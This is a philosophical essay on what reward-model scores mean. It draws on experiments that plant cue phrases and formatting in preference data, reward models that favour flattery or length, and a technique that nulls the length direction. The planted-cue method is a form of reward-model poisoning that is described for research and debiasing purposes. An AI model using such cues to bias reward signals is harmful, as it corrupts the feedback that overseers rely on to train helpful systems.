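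We reached this result without first assuming that a good answer is an accurate one. We needed to know what was true and what the raters believed, and to assume that both groups cared about the same things. So a model of beliefs can supply a standard without obvious circularity if we have independent evidence for the model. Lang and Forré illustrate the limit of this approach with an extreme case, in which a belief model has a single feature, "goodness". The model could record how much goodness each course of events contains and how much the rater believes it contains. It would fit any rater perfectly, but we would have to know what we were trying to infer before we could write it down.

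However, the resulting standard is what the raters would prefer if their beliefs were true, which is not the same as helpfulness. In the example, w = 0.5 remains after the correction, so an answer still earns some reward for agreeing with the user. To remove that reward, we need a reason why a taste for agreement shouldn't count, and no information about the raters' *beliefs* provides one. The method can correct the preferences of raters who were fooled, but it doesn't change those of raters who like flattery and know that it is flattery.

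This approach also doesn't establish what an existing reward model represents. A developer can calculate that the raters really valued accuracy at 1.5, but a network trained in the standard way on the choices of fooled raters was fitted to how the answers looked to them. We would still need an argument that its score represents the corrected value. The approach also explains the score's meaning by appeal to the raters' beliefs. Philosophers who want to explain all content in terms of causes can't stop there, because beliefs have content too, and the disjunction problem comes up again for those beliefs.

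### How far the approval reading gets

When a reward model is trained in the usual way on the choices of raters who liked flattery, the approval reading seems to me better supported than its rivals. It fits what the loss rewards, and it doesn't require us to say which raters are good. It also allows for error, because a model that has learned a shortcut is wrong about the raters.

Reading a reward model's score as "the raters would prefer this" requires us to say who the raters are. Suppose a developer trains on a pool in which half the raters choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time and the other half choose it 30% of the time. The best single prediction is 55%, which describes neither half. The score can still be correct about the pool, as an average household size of 2.4 can be correct, but it is then a statistical claim about a mixture of people. If the developer uses the model to train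 an assistant for a third group, a score that is correct about the pool may poorly predict what that group would like, let alone what would help them.

Another objection, which I think is less serious, is that approval can't cause the score because nobody has rated a new answer when the model scores it. But just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it, an answer can be one that raters would prefer before any of them has read it. The network responds to the text that would win them over, including the praise. This does bring the approval reading very close to the disjunctive one, since the two agree whenever raters reward praise at the same rate as the model does.

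The approval and disjunctive readings disagree when an answer contains more flattery than raters like. A rater may enjoy one compliment but find ten insulting. If the model's score keeps rising with every compliment, the model is wrong about the ten-compliment answer on the approval reading, but on the disjunctive reading it has correctly measured the mixture of quality and flattery. An ordinary preference dataset may contain few answers with ten compliments, but training a policy on this score rewards it for writing them.

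## Reward models trained on a planted phrase, and the appeal to learning history

With ordinary preference data, we can rarely be sure why a cue went with the chosen answers. Three groups of researchers removed this doubt by adding a stock phrase to the start of some answers that were already labelled. No rater's choice depended on the phrase, so it could only become a shortcut. Because we know how these reward models came to favour the phrase, they are a good test of theories in which a state's content depends on how the system learned to produce it.

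### "Yes, you are right."

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, used questions from Sharma and colleagues' work in which the user suggests an answer but says he isn't sure. His suggestion is sometimes wrong, but the preferred answer is always correct. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." before the preferred answer in 80% of the prompts where the user was right, and before the rejected answer in 20% of the prompts where he was wrong. The phrase therefore always introduced an answer that agreed with the user. If the two kinds of prompt were equally common, that answer was correct four times out of five.

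At test, the researchers reduced how often the phrase introduced the right answer rather than a wrong one, in steps from 80% to 10%. The ordinary reward model was a small network that scored text using BERT, an older language model. Its worst accuracy across these tests was 47%, slightly below the 49% of a model that assigned scores at random. A rule that always favoured the phrase, and guessed when neither answer had it, would have fallen to about 30% accuracy. So the ordinary model either learned something about the answers themselves or followed the phrase only some of the time.

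Ng and colleagues got a more striking result with shoe reviews. They selected training examples so that positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, then trained reward models to prefer the correct classification of each review. When they varied this association in the test data, the ordinary model's worst accuracy was 31%, well below chance.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, planted the same phrase in HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. They varied how much of the data they contaminated and how often the phrase landed on the chosen answer. They then compared accuracy on unaltered pairs with accuracy on pairs where they had added the phrase to the rejected answer. With 80% contamination, the ordinary reward model had these results:

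| How often the planted phrase was on the chosen answer | Accuracy on unaltered pairs | Accuracy with the phrase on the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.3% | 90.7% |
| 50% | 86.3% | 85.3% |
| 70% | 86.4% | 79.7% |

In the bottom row, the phrase led the model to favour worse answers. In the top row, the phrase had become a sign of a bad answer, so adding it to the rejected answer made the test easier. The same four words could raise or lower a score depending on which answers they had accompanied in training. The one-point gap in the middle row probably means little. The overall accuracies that Li and colleagues report are close to averages of the two columns weighted by the contamination rate. This suggests that the columns come from different test pairs and that only about a fifth of the pairs were unaltered.

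In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", which they describe as sycophantic although it flatters nobody. They started with a language model already trained on answers that mostly opened with the phrase. They then added the phrase to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in Anthropic's preference data. At test they added it to 30% of both chosen and rejected answers, so it no longer helped to identify the better one. The ordinary reward model's accuracy was 59.2% on held-out pairs from the same data, compared with 70.6% for one trained and tested without the phrase. On four other datasets, average accuracy fell from 59.7% to 53.9%.

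The fall to 59.2% is more than we would expect if the phrase merely overrode otherwise sound judgments. If the researchers added the phrase to each test answer independently, exactly one answer had it in 42% of pairs. If the phrase decided all of those pairs, getting half of them right, and the model kept its 70.6% accuracy on the rest, overall accuracy would be about 62%. If both answers in a pair always received the phrase together, it should have favored neither. Either way, the model seems to have become worse at judging the rest of the answer. Perhaps the phrase predicted so many labels that learning about quality helped the model less, or perhaps the altered starting model was already worse.

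All three papers try to stop the score from depending on the cue. Li and colleagues penalise the reward model if another network can predict from the reward model's hidden states which answer has the cue. Ng and colleagues and Yang and colleagues split the internal representation in two and let only one part affect the score. These remedies helped considerably. Accuracy in the bottom-right cell of the table rose to 86.2%, the worst accuracy in the first experiment rose to 63%, and the 11.4-point loss in Yang and colleagues' experiment shrank to 1.7 points.

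### What training selects for

An invented example helps show why training produces these responses. In each of 1,000 pairs of answers, a cue marks one answer. A quality signal, meaning any evidence of quality the network can find in the text, also points to one. The cue marks the preferred answer in 80% of pairs, and the quality signal points to it in 75%. The two are independent given the label, which records the preferred answer, so the quality signal is equally likely to be right whether or not the cue is.

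| | Quality signal points to the preferred answer | Quality signal points to the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cue marks the preferred answer | 600 | 200 |
| Cue marks the rejected answer | 150 | 50 |

The weights that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss are the log-odds of each signal's being right:

cue: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.386

quality: ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.099

When the signals conflict, the answer with the cue scores 0.288 higher, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a probability of 0.571 of being preferred. This exactly matches the labels, which prefer that answer in 200 of the 350 conflicts. When both signals favour the same answer, it scores 2.485 higher and its probability is 0.923, which also matches the labels (600 of 650). A model that uses only the quality signal has an average loss of 0.562, and adding the cue reduces this to 0.415, so training favours keeping the response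 to the cue.

When the cue conflicts with quality, the model always follows the cue, so it is right on 80% of pairs. If a test puts the cue on the preferred answer in only 20% of pairs, the model's accuracy falls to 20%. The accuracy of Li and colleagues' model fell much less, probably because real differences in quality vary in size and a large one can outweigh a phrase.

The resulting score is a weighted sum of quality and the cue. This fits the disjunctive reading, on which the score represents a mixture of the two, but someone who cared only about finding the better answer would compute the same sum if they treated the cue as evidence. A doctor who gives weight to both a fever and a rash when diagnosing measles doesn't think measles is a mixture of the two. So we can't tell from the form of the score whether the cue is part of what the score represents or only evidence for it. Philosophers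 who appeal to learning hope to settle this by looking at the model's learning history.

### Foxes in the classroom

Fred Dretske's 1981 theory divides a learner's life into a training period and the time after it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a teacher trains the learner to respond to real dogs and not to foxes or stuffed dogs, in good light and without distractions. When training ends, the learner's state has acquired the function of responding to dogs, so if a fox later causes that state, the learner has made a mistake.

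Fodor objected in 1984 that there is no principled point at which learning ends. Children sometimes misuse a word for a long time before they settle on its correct use, and perhaps nobody ever stops learning. This is less of a problem for a reward model, because its weights stop changing when its developers end the training run.

Another of Fodor's objections is harder to avoid. Suppose that after training, the learner sees a fox and responds as if to a dog. He would have responded the same way to that fox on the last day of training, so we could just as well say that training taught him to respond to dogs or foxes, and that he has made no mistake. Appealing to the teacher's intention to teach him "dog" explains the content of his response by the content of the intention, which also needs explaining.

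The planted-phrase experiments already included the kind of correction that Dretske's defenders might say a teacher would have made on the last day of learning. Between 20% and 30% of the phrases were on rejected answers in the main conditions, and each of those pairs pushed the network to give the phrase less weight. The corrections didn't remove the response because pushes in the other direction balanced them. Suppose the phrase is the only signal, has a weight of 1.386, and marks the preferred answer in 800 of 1,000 pairs. Each of those 800 pairs pushes the weight up by 0.2, and each of the other 200 pushes it down by 0.8. Both totals are 160, so the weight stops changing and the network still responds to the phrase.

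Under Dretske's early definition of information, a state carries the information that a dog is present only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability of a dog is 1. In the example of 1,000 pairs, the higher-scoring answer always has the planted phrase but is the preferred answer only 80% of the time. By this standard, a higher score carries the information that the answer has the phrase, but not that it is the better answer. Applied strictly, the theory would imply that the score is about the phrase alone, which is worse than the disjunctive reading, where helpfulness is at least part of the content.

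### Why the network connected the phrase to the score

Dretske's 1988 account concerns why a state came to control behaviour. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, explains the account using two kinds of cause. The triggering cause is the state that sets off the behaviour now, and the structuring cause is the past learning that connected the state to the behaviour. Before learning, the state already indicates some condition in the environment. Learning recruits the state to control behaviour because it indicates that condition, and the state thereby acquires the function of representing it.

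We can extend Dretske's account from animals to reward models. The state is an internal response to "Yes, you are right.", and the behaviour is a higher score. The structuring cause is the series of weight changes that connected the two. We then have to ask what the internal response indicated that made training connect it to a higher score.

The phrase was equally easy to detect in all three of Li and colleagues' conditions, but it raised scores only when it usually accompanied the chosen answer. When it usually accompanied the rejected answer, it apparently lowered them. So training recruited the response because the phrase went with chosen answers, not just because the response indicated the phrase. This is a good reason to reject the conclusion that the score is about the phrase alone.

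We still have to say whether the response's function is to indicate that an answer is helpful or that it has the winning label. Both correlated with the phrase, and in Ng and colleagues' question data they always coincided, because the correct answer had the winning label in every pair. Buckner raises this problem for Dretske with the example of a bird whose internal state indicates, to different degrees, a housefly, a fly, prey and a small dark moving speck. All four correlate with food to some extent, and reinforcement learning responds only to how closely each correlates with reward. Buckner concludes that Dretske faces a dilemma. If the correlation during learning must be perfect, the theory can select one content, but it describes learning unrealistically and rules out mistakes during it. If a weaker correlation is enough, mistakes are possible, but too many contents qualify.

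### Dogs and things that look like dogs

The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on both temperature and air pressure. We could use it to measure either, so the mercury's physical behaviour doesn't settle which one it measures. The Encyclopedia uses this example to explain why many philosophers appeal to function. On their view, a state's content depends on the function that evolution or learning selected it for. A state can therefore have the function of responding to dogs even when a fox has caused it.

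The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes several versions of this idea. Millikan applies her Normal conditions to the parts of a system that use a state, and takes the state's content to be what had to be true for those parts to do their job. David Papineau starts with desires. He holds that a desire is for whatever effect it was selected to produce, and that a belief's content is the condition that guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy the desire. His account is hard to apply to a reward model, which has no obvious desires. Karen Neander bases content on what a sensory system was selected to respond to.

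These theories have their own version of the disjunction problem. Suppose some rabbits develop neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. Dogs catch fewer of these rabbits, so the neurons spread. Fodor argued that we can equally well say evolution selected the neurons for responding to dogs or for responding to things that look like dogs, since rabbits that freeze at anything doglike also survive. Millikan and Neander replied that avoiding dogs explains the rabbits' success, because dogs eat rabbits and look-alikes don't. Nicholas Agar's position suggests a further difficulty. If we want the best explanation of the rabbits' success, perhaps the neurons represent a predator with certain features rather than a dog as such.

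In a reward model's training, the label plays the same role as the dog's bite, since it determines which responses training keeps. We can therefore ask which features of an answer would have changed its label if they had been different. The planted phrase would not have, because the researchers added it after the answers were labelled. Like a doglike appearance, the phrase was correlated with what determined the outcome but did not affect the outcome itself. If raters enjoy flattery, however, adding it to an answer can change the label. Flattery then helps determine which responses training keeps, as a dog's look-alike would if it also bit, so Millikan and Neander's reply no longer gives us a reason to leave flattery out of the content.

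### Two ways to explain why the phrase stayed

There is a good argument that the planted phrase belongs in the content, or at least that helpfulness doesn't. As with flattery that raters enjoy, training kept the response to the phrase because the phrase predicted the labels. It would have made the same weight changes if the raters had loved the phrase. If the explanation stops there, the network's function is to predict which answer has the winning label, which supports the approval reading. A description closer to the network's actual behaviour could be the disjunctive reading, that training selected it to give high scores to answers that are good or have the phrase. The fall in the loss from 0.562 to 0.415 gives this reading some support, since responding to both was better than responding to quality alone.

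But Millikan would also ask why the phrase predicted the labels. It did so only because the researchers had put it mostly on answers that were already preferred, which in Ng and colleagues' experiment were the correct ones. Neander's theory makes this argument more precise with a condition she introduced to explain why seeing represents an object and not the light it reflects. Evolution selected the visual system for responding to the light because that was a means of responding to the object, and the reverse isn't true. Similarly, responding to the phrase was a means of giving correct answers high scores, and not the other way around. By this condition, a high score for a wrong answer with the phrase is a failure, which supports the helpfulness reading.

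I find the argument from means more convincing for planted phrases, because an explanation that stops at the labels doesn't explain why the phrase was useful. But the argument mainly counts against the disjunctive reading. The high score is also a mistake on the approval reading, since no rater preferred an answer for having the phrase. And if the correct answer always has the winning label, the dataset can't separate helpfulness from approval.

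The argument also requires the network to have some grasp of quality apart from the phrase. Neander holds that evolution can't select a system for a sensitivity it never had. On her view, a frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving rather than food, because the frog's eyes can't respond to nutritional value. Millikan's theory implies that it represents frog food. If a reward model could respond only to the phrase, Neander's theory would imply that training selected it to respond to the phrase, however often the phrase accompanied correct answers. The ordinary model in Li and colleagues' experiment judged 86.4% of unaltered pairs correctly, so it must have responded to something else in the answers that the raters valued.

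### When the raters like the cue

The argument from means doesn't extend to raters who like a cue for its own sake. Li and colleagues imitated such raters in another experiment, this time with formatting. They began with 71,600 pairs of answers from the UltraFeedback dataset, keeping only pairs whose ratings clearly differed. They then added pairs in which one answer had bold text and the other was identical but unformatted, and labelled the bold one as preferred. These made up 0.7% of the training data. For another 1.4%, they added pairs in which one answer was formatted as a list, and labelled the list as preferred. An ordinary reward model trained on this data preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time, compared with 49.0% and 52.5% without the added pairs.

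The bold text predicted the winning label, just as "Yes, you are right." had. But the content was the same, so the bold text can't have predicted the label by accompanying better content. The only explanation is that whoever assigned the label favoured bold text. Responding to the formatting was not a way of responding to helpfulness, so the argument gives us no reason to call the high score a mistake. The same is true when a rater chooses a less helpful answer because it flatters the user.

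Ng and colleagues reach a similar limit mathematically. They prove that, under certain assumptions, one can separate genuine grounds for preference from spurious ones without knowing the spurious ones in advance, provided that different raters rely on different spurious features. The method keeps what all the raters have in common, so if every rater rewards flattery, it can't distinguish flattery from a genuine ground.

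Some raters fall between these cases. A rater may reward a confident tone because he believes that confident answers are usually accurate. He is using tone to find accurate answers, so perhaps the network that learns from him also has the function of finding them, though indirectly. But we can say this only if we know what the rater was trying to do, so his aim helps to explain the content of the score, much as the teacher's intention did in the reply to Fodor.

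### Does training a network count as selection?

Fodor doubted that natural selection could act on individual brain states. It might make a brain larger or more folded, but it seems unlikely to have selected for individual representations of dogs, let alone of skyscrapers. Partly for this reason, some philosophers prefer functions that come from learning. Training a neural network doesn't have this problem, since it can adjust every weight.

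Several philosophers have applied the idea of selected functions to language models. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, compares training with evolution as part of a case that language models meet five conditions that theories place on representation. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training on human preferences can give a model's internal states functions that concern the world and not just text. Patrick Butlin says that what a system can represent depends on the tasks it performs, and has argued that a model with only linguistic tasks can't represent the objects its text describes. One could argue similarly that a reward model whose only task is to predict labels represents only what the raters would choose.

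These arguments are mainly about whether language models represent the world at all. Even if training gives a reward model's score a selected function, we still have to decide whether the score represents "helpful" or "helpful or flattering". Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument also depends on why raters prefer the answers they do. Preference training may well select for truth if raters choose true answers because they are true. But if raters choose whichever answer agrees with them, training selects for agreement and favors true answers only when the raters are right.

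Another question is whether training resembles selection closely enough to give a network's parts functions. Evolution works on a population whose members vary and reproduce, while gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, usually changes a single network in small calculated steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin Garson has argued that keeping some things and not others could count as selection even if nothing reproduces. On this view, strengthening some connections between neurons could give those connections functions. The case for reward models is similar, although gradient descent doesn't try out rival connections and keep the ones that work best.

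The argument from means has a more troubling consequence for two reward models with the same weights. Suppose two developers have identical training files in which a compliment usually appears on the chosen answer. At one company, the raters chose those answers because they liked the compliment. At the other, they chose on merit, and a script later added the compliment to most of the chosen answers by mistake. If the developers use the same starting weights and settings, they will get identical networks. But the argument implies that a high score means "helpful" at the second company and gives no reason to say so at the first.

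A more extreme version of this problem is the philosophical thought experiment of Swampman, a creature that forms by chance and matches a living man particle for particle. Since Swampman has no history of selection, the usual theories of selected functions imply that he has no beliefs, which many people find hard to believe. Defenders of these theories reply that some things depend on history. For example, two people could be physically identical even though only one is your daughter. If the defenders are right, the developers could inspect every weight in both networks and still not know whether a high score for the compliment was a mistake. They would have to find out how the compliment got into the file.

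## Padded answers, and Fodor's test of asymmetric dependence

Fodor's solution to the disjunction problem, published in 1987 and revised in 1990, uses only how a state's causes depend on one another now, not how the state came to have them. Two developers with identical networks would not need to know how a compliment got into their training files, because the networks would respond the same way to anything we did to them. If the theory works, we could experiment on the reward model itself to find out whether a high score for a bad answer is a mistake.

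Length is a good cue for trying Fodor's test, because researchers have already removed much of one reward model's response to length and measured what was left.

### The law that the others depend on

Foxes cause the "dog" state only because they look like dogs and dogs cause it. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too. But someone who learned to tell the two animals apart would stop responding to foxes and go on responding to dogs. So the link from foxes depends on the link from dogs, and not the other way round. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory, a state means "dog" if it meets three conditions:

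1. It is a law that dogs cause the state.
2. If anything else actually causes the state, its doing so depends asymmetrically on dogs' causing it.
3. The dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the law about dogs would break the others at once.

A law in this sense covers more than past cases, so it implies that a dog nobody has met yet would cause the state too.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's. Food makes a dog salivate, and after a trainer has rung a bell at enough meals, the bell alone makes it salivate, but only because food did first. If that kind of dependence counted, salivation would mean food, and a dog that salivated at a bell with no food around would be misrepresenting something. But salivation isn't a thought and can't be false. Fodor answers that the bell's effect depends on food's effect only in the dog's past. If the dog stopped responding to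 food now, the bell could still make it salivate.

The theory also has to rule out "dog or fox" as the state's meaning. Suppose there is a law that dogs cause the state and a mixed law that dogs or foxes cause it. If the dog law failed, the mixed law would fail too, since foxes cause the state only because dogs do. But the mixed law could fail without the dog law failing, since dogs might still be enough by themselves. The dog law is therefore the basic one, and the state means "dog". This works only if the mixed law is that either animal is enough to cause the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* add that Fodor explained the step differently in 1987 and 1990, and that neither explanation is quite this one.

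Fodor's test still allows mixed contents. In *Covariance II*, a chapter on the 1987 version, Robert Cummins explains that if a state has two causes, A and B, and neither depends on the other, the state means "A or B". This is an advantage over the probabilistic theory that could never assign a mixed content, even to a model built to have one.

### Breaking one link at a time

Fodor's theory is about thoughts, but it suggests a test for reward models. A correct answer takes the place of the dog, and a padded wrong answer takes the place of the fox. We break the link from length to score and check whether correct answers still outscore wrong ones. Then we restore that link, break the link from correctness to score, and check whether length still affects the score.

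| With the length link broken, does correctness still raise scores? | With the correctness link broken, does length still raise scores? | What Fodor's conditions imply |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Length depends on correctness, so a high score for a padded wrong answer is a mistake |
| Yes | Yes | Neither depends on the other, which favours a mixed content |
| No | Yes | Correctness depends on length, so the score is about length |
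| No | No | Each depends on the other, and the conditions select neither |

We can't answer the test's questions from the scores alone. Two networks could each have an internal quantity q that is 2 for correct answers and 1 for wrong ones. For a padded answer, one network adds 1.5 to q and the other multiplies q by 2.5.

| Answer | Network that adds | Network that multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and padded | 3.5 | 5.0 |
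| Wrong and padded | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Correct and plain | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Wrong and plain | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The networks rank the four answers identically, and both prefer the padded wrong answer to the plain correct one. If we stop either network from responding to padding, correct answers still score 1 higher than wrong ones. But if we set q to 0, padding still adds 1.5 in the network that adds, while every score in the network that multiplies becomes 0, so padding makes no difference. By Fodor's conditions, the score of 2.5 for a padded wrong answer is a mistake in the network that multiplies, but we have no grounds for calling it a mistake in the network that adds.

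### Padded answers to school maths problems

*One Bias After Another* reports an experiment that covers part of this test, although it doesn't discuss Fodor. The researchers used five reward models. Four were recent, and most of them were close to the best available. The fifth was an older model that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, built on the language model DeBERTa.

The questions came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect attempt for each problem. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct answer at two or three times the length, adding explanation and context but keeping the result, and these verbose answers averaged 477 words. Each reward model chose between a correct and an incorrect answer,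 once with the concise correct version and once with the verbose one. A reward model unaffected by length should be right equally often in both comparisons.

The researchers then tried to remove the effect of length by nulling. They averaged the hidden states that a reward model produced for verbose correct answers, subtracted the average for concise correct ones, and scaled the difference to a length of 1. The result, p, is the direction in which the hidden state moves when an answer gets longer. For every answer, they then removed the part of the hidden state h that lay along p:

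h′ = h − (p · h) p

Nulling requires no retraining. If the score is w · h, where w holds the weights of the final linear layer, nulling lowers it by (p · h)(w · p). In a made-up two-dimensional example, p is (0.6, 0.8) and w is (1, 0.5), so w · p is 1. A long answer with the hidden state (2, 4) falls from 4.0 to −0.4, and a short answer with the hidden state (2, 1) falls from 2.5 to 0.5. The long answer goes from leading by 1.5 to trailing by 0.9.

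The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each reward model preferred the correct answer.

| Reward model | Concise, before nulling | Concise, after | Verbose, before nulling | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
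| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The researchers also applied the maths-based direction to RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark that includes chat, reasoning and safety. The rank correlation between DeBERTa's scores and answer length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. (It would be 1 if longer answers always scored higher, and 0 if there were no trend.) Nulling did little damage to accuracy overall, with the mean over the five models going from 70.1% to 69.3%.

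The correlation of 0.611 probably overstates how much length affected DeBERTa's choices, because it pools answers to different prompts. The pairwise loss doesn't fix the level of the scores on each prompt, so a correlation could arise merely because prompts that call for long answers also have higher scores. In a separate test that compared answers to the same maths question, the correlation was smaller, at 0.297, and nulling reduced it to −0.005.

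### A model that couldn't tell right from wrong

DeBERTa performed at about chance when both answers were of ordinary length, but it chose the correct answer 83.7% of the time when that answer was verbose. Its reward for length doesn't seem to depend on a reward for correctness, because it hardly rewarded correctness at all. So the dependence in Fodor's second condition is missing. The law in his first condition is missing too, at least for these maths problems, because correct answers didn't cause higher scores than incorrect ones.

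Nulling slightly lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on concise answers, by an amount that could be chance. If DeBERTa had responded to correctness but its bias toward length had hidden this, nulling should have raised that accuracy, since the incorrect answers were 13 words longer on average. DeBERTa did no better on RewardBench 2, where the preferred answers scored 0.514 on average and the rejected ones 0.509. Its accuracy there fell from 26.4% to 24.2%, a drop that doesn't show in the average over five models.

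A different test gives some reason for doubt. When DeBERTa had to pick the best of 64 answers to each of 807 maths questions, nulling raised the share of correct picks from 32.8% to 36.4%. Perhaps the model responds weakly to correctness, and nulling let that response affect its picks. Or perhaps the longest of the 64 answers were more often wrong, and the model improved just because it stopped choosing them.

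The experiment also included no verbose *wrong* answers. The longer versions explained each step, so DeBERTa may have recognised correct working only when the answer spelled it out. Nulling would then have removed this ability along with the response to length, because the direction p comes from answers that differ in both length and explanation. We could reject this explanation if DeBERTa also scored a verbose wrong answer higher than a plain correct one. The simpler account is that DeBERTa rewarded length, which also fits the 0.611 on RewardBench 2, but the maths results alone don't prove it.

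If the simpler account is right, Fodor's theory gives us no grounds for calling a padded answer's high score a mistake. But we can't conclude that the score is correct. The Encyclopedia notes that causal theorists usually offer their conditions as sufficient for meaning, not necessary. A state that doesn't meet them may still mean something for another reason.

The conditions also don't show that DeBERTa's score means "long". DeBERTa also penalised hedging. In multiple-choice maths, it scored a wrong answer that began "The answer is" above the same answer with an admission of uncertainty in 73.3% of cases, even though the admission made the answer longer. It also tended to favour whichever option came last in a list. If these responses don't depend on the response to length, "long" fails the second condition just as "correct" does. In that case, there is no single law on which the others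 depend, and Fodor's theory assigns the score no content.

### If longer answers used to be better

Raters may have preferred longer answers in the training data because those answers explained more, and training would then have strengthened the reward model's response to length. We don't know whether this happened with DeBERTa. If it did, the argument from means would apply to length as it did to the planted phrase, and a high score for padding would be a failure.

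Fodor's third condition excludes this history. Length would be like the bell, which causes salivation because food once did. DeBERTa's weights no longer change, so if long answers stopped being better tomorrow, it would keep rewarding them just as much. The history-based theories and Fodor's therefore imply opposite conclusions about the same padded answer. If a developer repeatedly retrained the model on new comparisons, the reward for length might fade once long answers stopped being better. But that would take at least one more training run, and Fodor requires the other links to break immediately.

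Cummins argues against asymmetric dependence with a story about learning. A tribe needs mice for a potion, and mice have become so rare that the children practise catching shrews. One of them, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse and couldn't tell one from a shrew. She wouldn't respond to shrews if the tribe didn't want mice, and she wouldn't respond to mice if she hadn't practised on shrews. Since neither response depends more on the other, asymmetric dependence seems to imply that her internal state means "shrew or mouse". Cummins holds that it means "mouse", because the purpose of the training is to catch a mouse. Fodor answers such cases with his third condition, which counts only present dispositions, however someone learned to respond. Cummins finds this reply rather ad hoc.

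Many developers are in the tribe's position. They want helpful answers, which are hard to identify, so they train on ratings, which are easy to collect. The reason Broomhilda's state means "mouse" may not carry over to the score, because Broomhilda knows that mice work in the potion and shrews don't, while DeBERTa's training need not have taught it that helpful answers and highly rated answers are different things. If it didn't, only the people who arranged the training had its purpose in mind.

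### Newer models that mark padding down

The four newer models responded to padding in the opposite way. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the concise correct answer to the wrong one in 81.2% of pairs, but the verbose correct answer in only 56.2%. Making the correct answer longer therefore seems to have made it lose in a quarter of the pairs. The four models' developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and *One Bias After Another* suggests that such efforts can go too far.

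For these models the cue is brevity, and a short wrong answer that beats a long correct one plays the role of the fox. Nulling raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose answers to 75.5% and changed none of the four models' accuracy on concise answers by more than 0.7 points. The largest loss among them on RewardBench 2 was AllenAI-Llama-8B's, from 79.8% to 77.9%. So the link from correctness to score survived when the researchers weakened the link from length to score. The newer models thus pass the first half of the test, while DeBERTa was not sensitive enough to correctness for the test to apply.

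The researchers didn't run the half of the test that checks whether the reward for brevity also survives if we break the link from correctness to score. Their results on hedging come closest to it. For each question, they recorded whether a reward model ranked the correct answer above the wrong ones. They also compared the correct answer, stated plainly, with the same answer after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The table shows how often the plain version scored higher before any nulling.

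| Reward model and test | Questions the model ranked correctly | Questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B, multiple-choice maths | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, PlausibleQA (factual questions with plausible wrong options) | 84.6% | 23.5% |

Only AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA behaved as though its preference for plain statements depended on recognising the correct answer. In the other 15 combinations of a newer model and a test, the plain version won at least 78.9% of the time even on questions the model got wrong. The preference for confident wording thus seems to persist when sensitivity to correctness fails. If the preference for brevity is similar, the newer models would fail the second half of Fodor's test, and their high scores for short wrong answers wouldn't count as mistakes under his theory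 either.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a model can get some questions wrong without breaking a law. A short-sighted man who misses one dog in five may still have a "dog" state that dogs cause by law. Cummins discusses this under the heading of omniscience. As he reads the 1987 theory, any cat must cause the "cat" state if it gets a fair chance, and it is hard to define a fair chance without assuming that the observer draws the right conclusions about cats. The same difficulty arises when we apply Fodor's first condition to the newer models, which preferred the concise correct answer in 75% to 85% of pairs. We could call this preference a law with exceptions for problems that are too hard, but only if "too hard" means more than that the model gets them wrong. Otherwise any tendency would qualify as a law.

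There is also probably no single law connecting length to these models' scores. They gave padded maths answers lower scores, but on RewardBench 2 their scores rose with length, with correlations between 0.267 and 0.465. Longer answers may really be better there, or the prompts that need them may have higher scores. Nulling didn't remove these correlations, and it strengthened AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 0.369 to 0.441. We can say only that the models penalise padding in maths answers, so a test of Fodor's theory would have to break that narrower link.

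### Does nulling break a law?

Nulling changes a network's output by editing one direction in its last hidden state. Fodor's conditions are about what would happen if longer answers no longer caused higher scores, and that could happen in many ways.

Nulling may not remove all the information about length. In a related test, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell verbose from concise answers by their hidden states, then removed the direction it used and trained another. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier's success fell from 0.837 to 0.608 for DeBERTa, but only from 1.000 to 0.770 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, so a good deal of information about length remained in other directions. This matters little for DeBERTa, whose scores had almost stopped following length. It matters more for a model like Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, where the part of the length response that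 survived may or may not be the part that depends on correctness.

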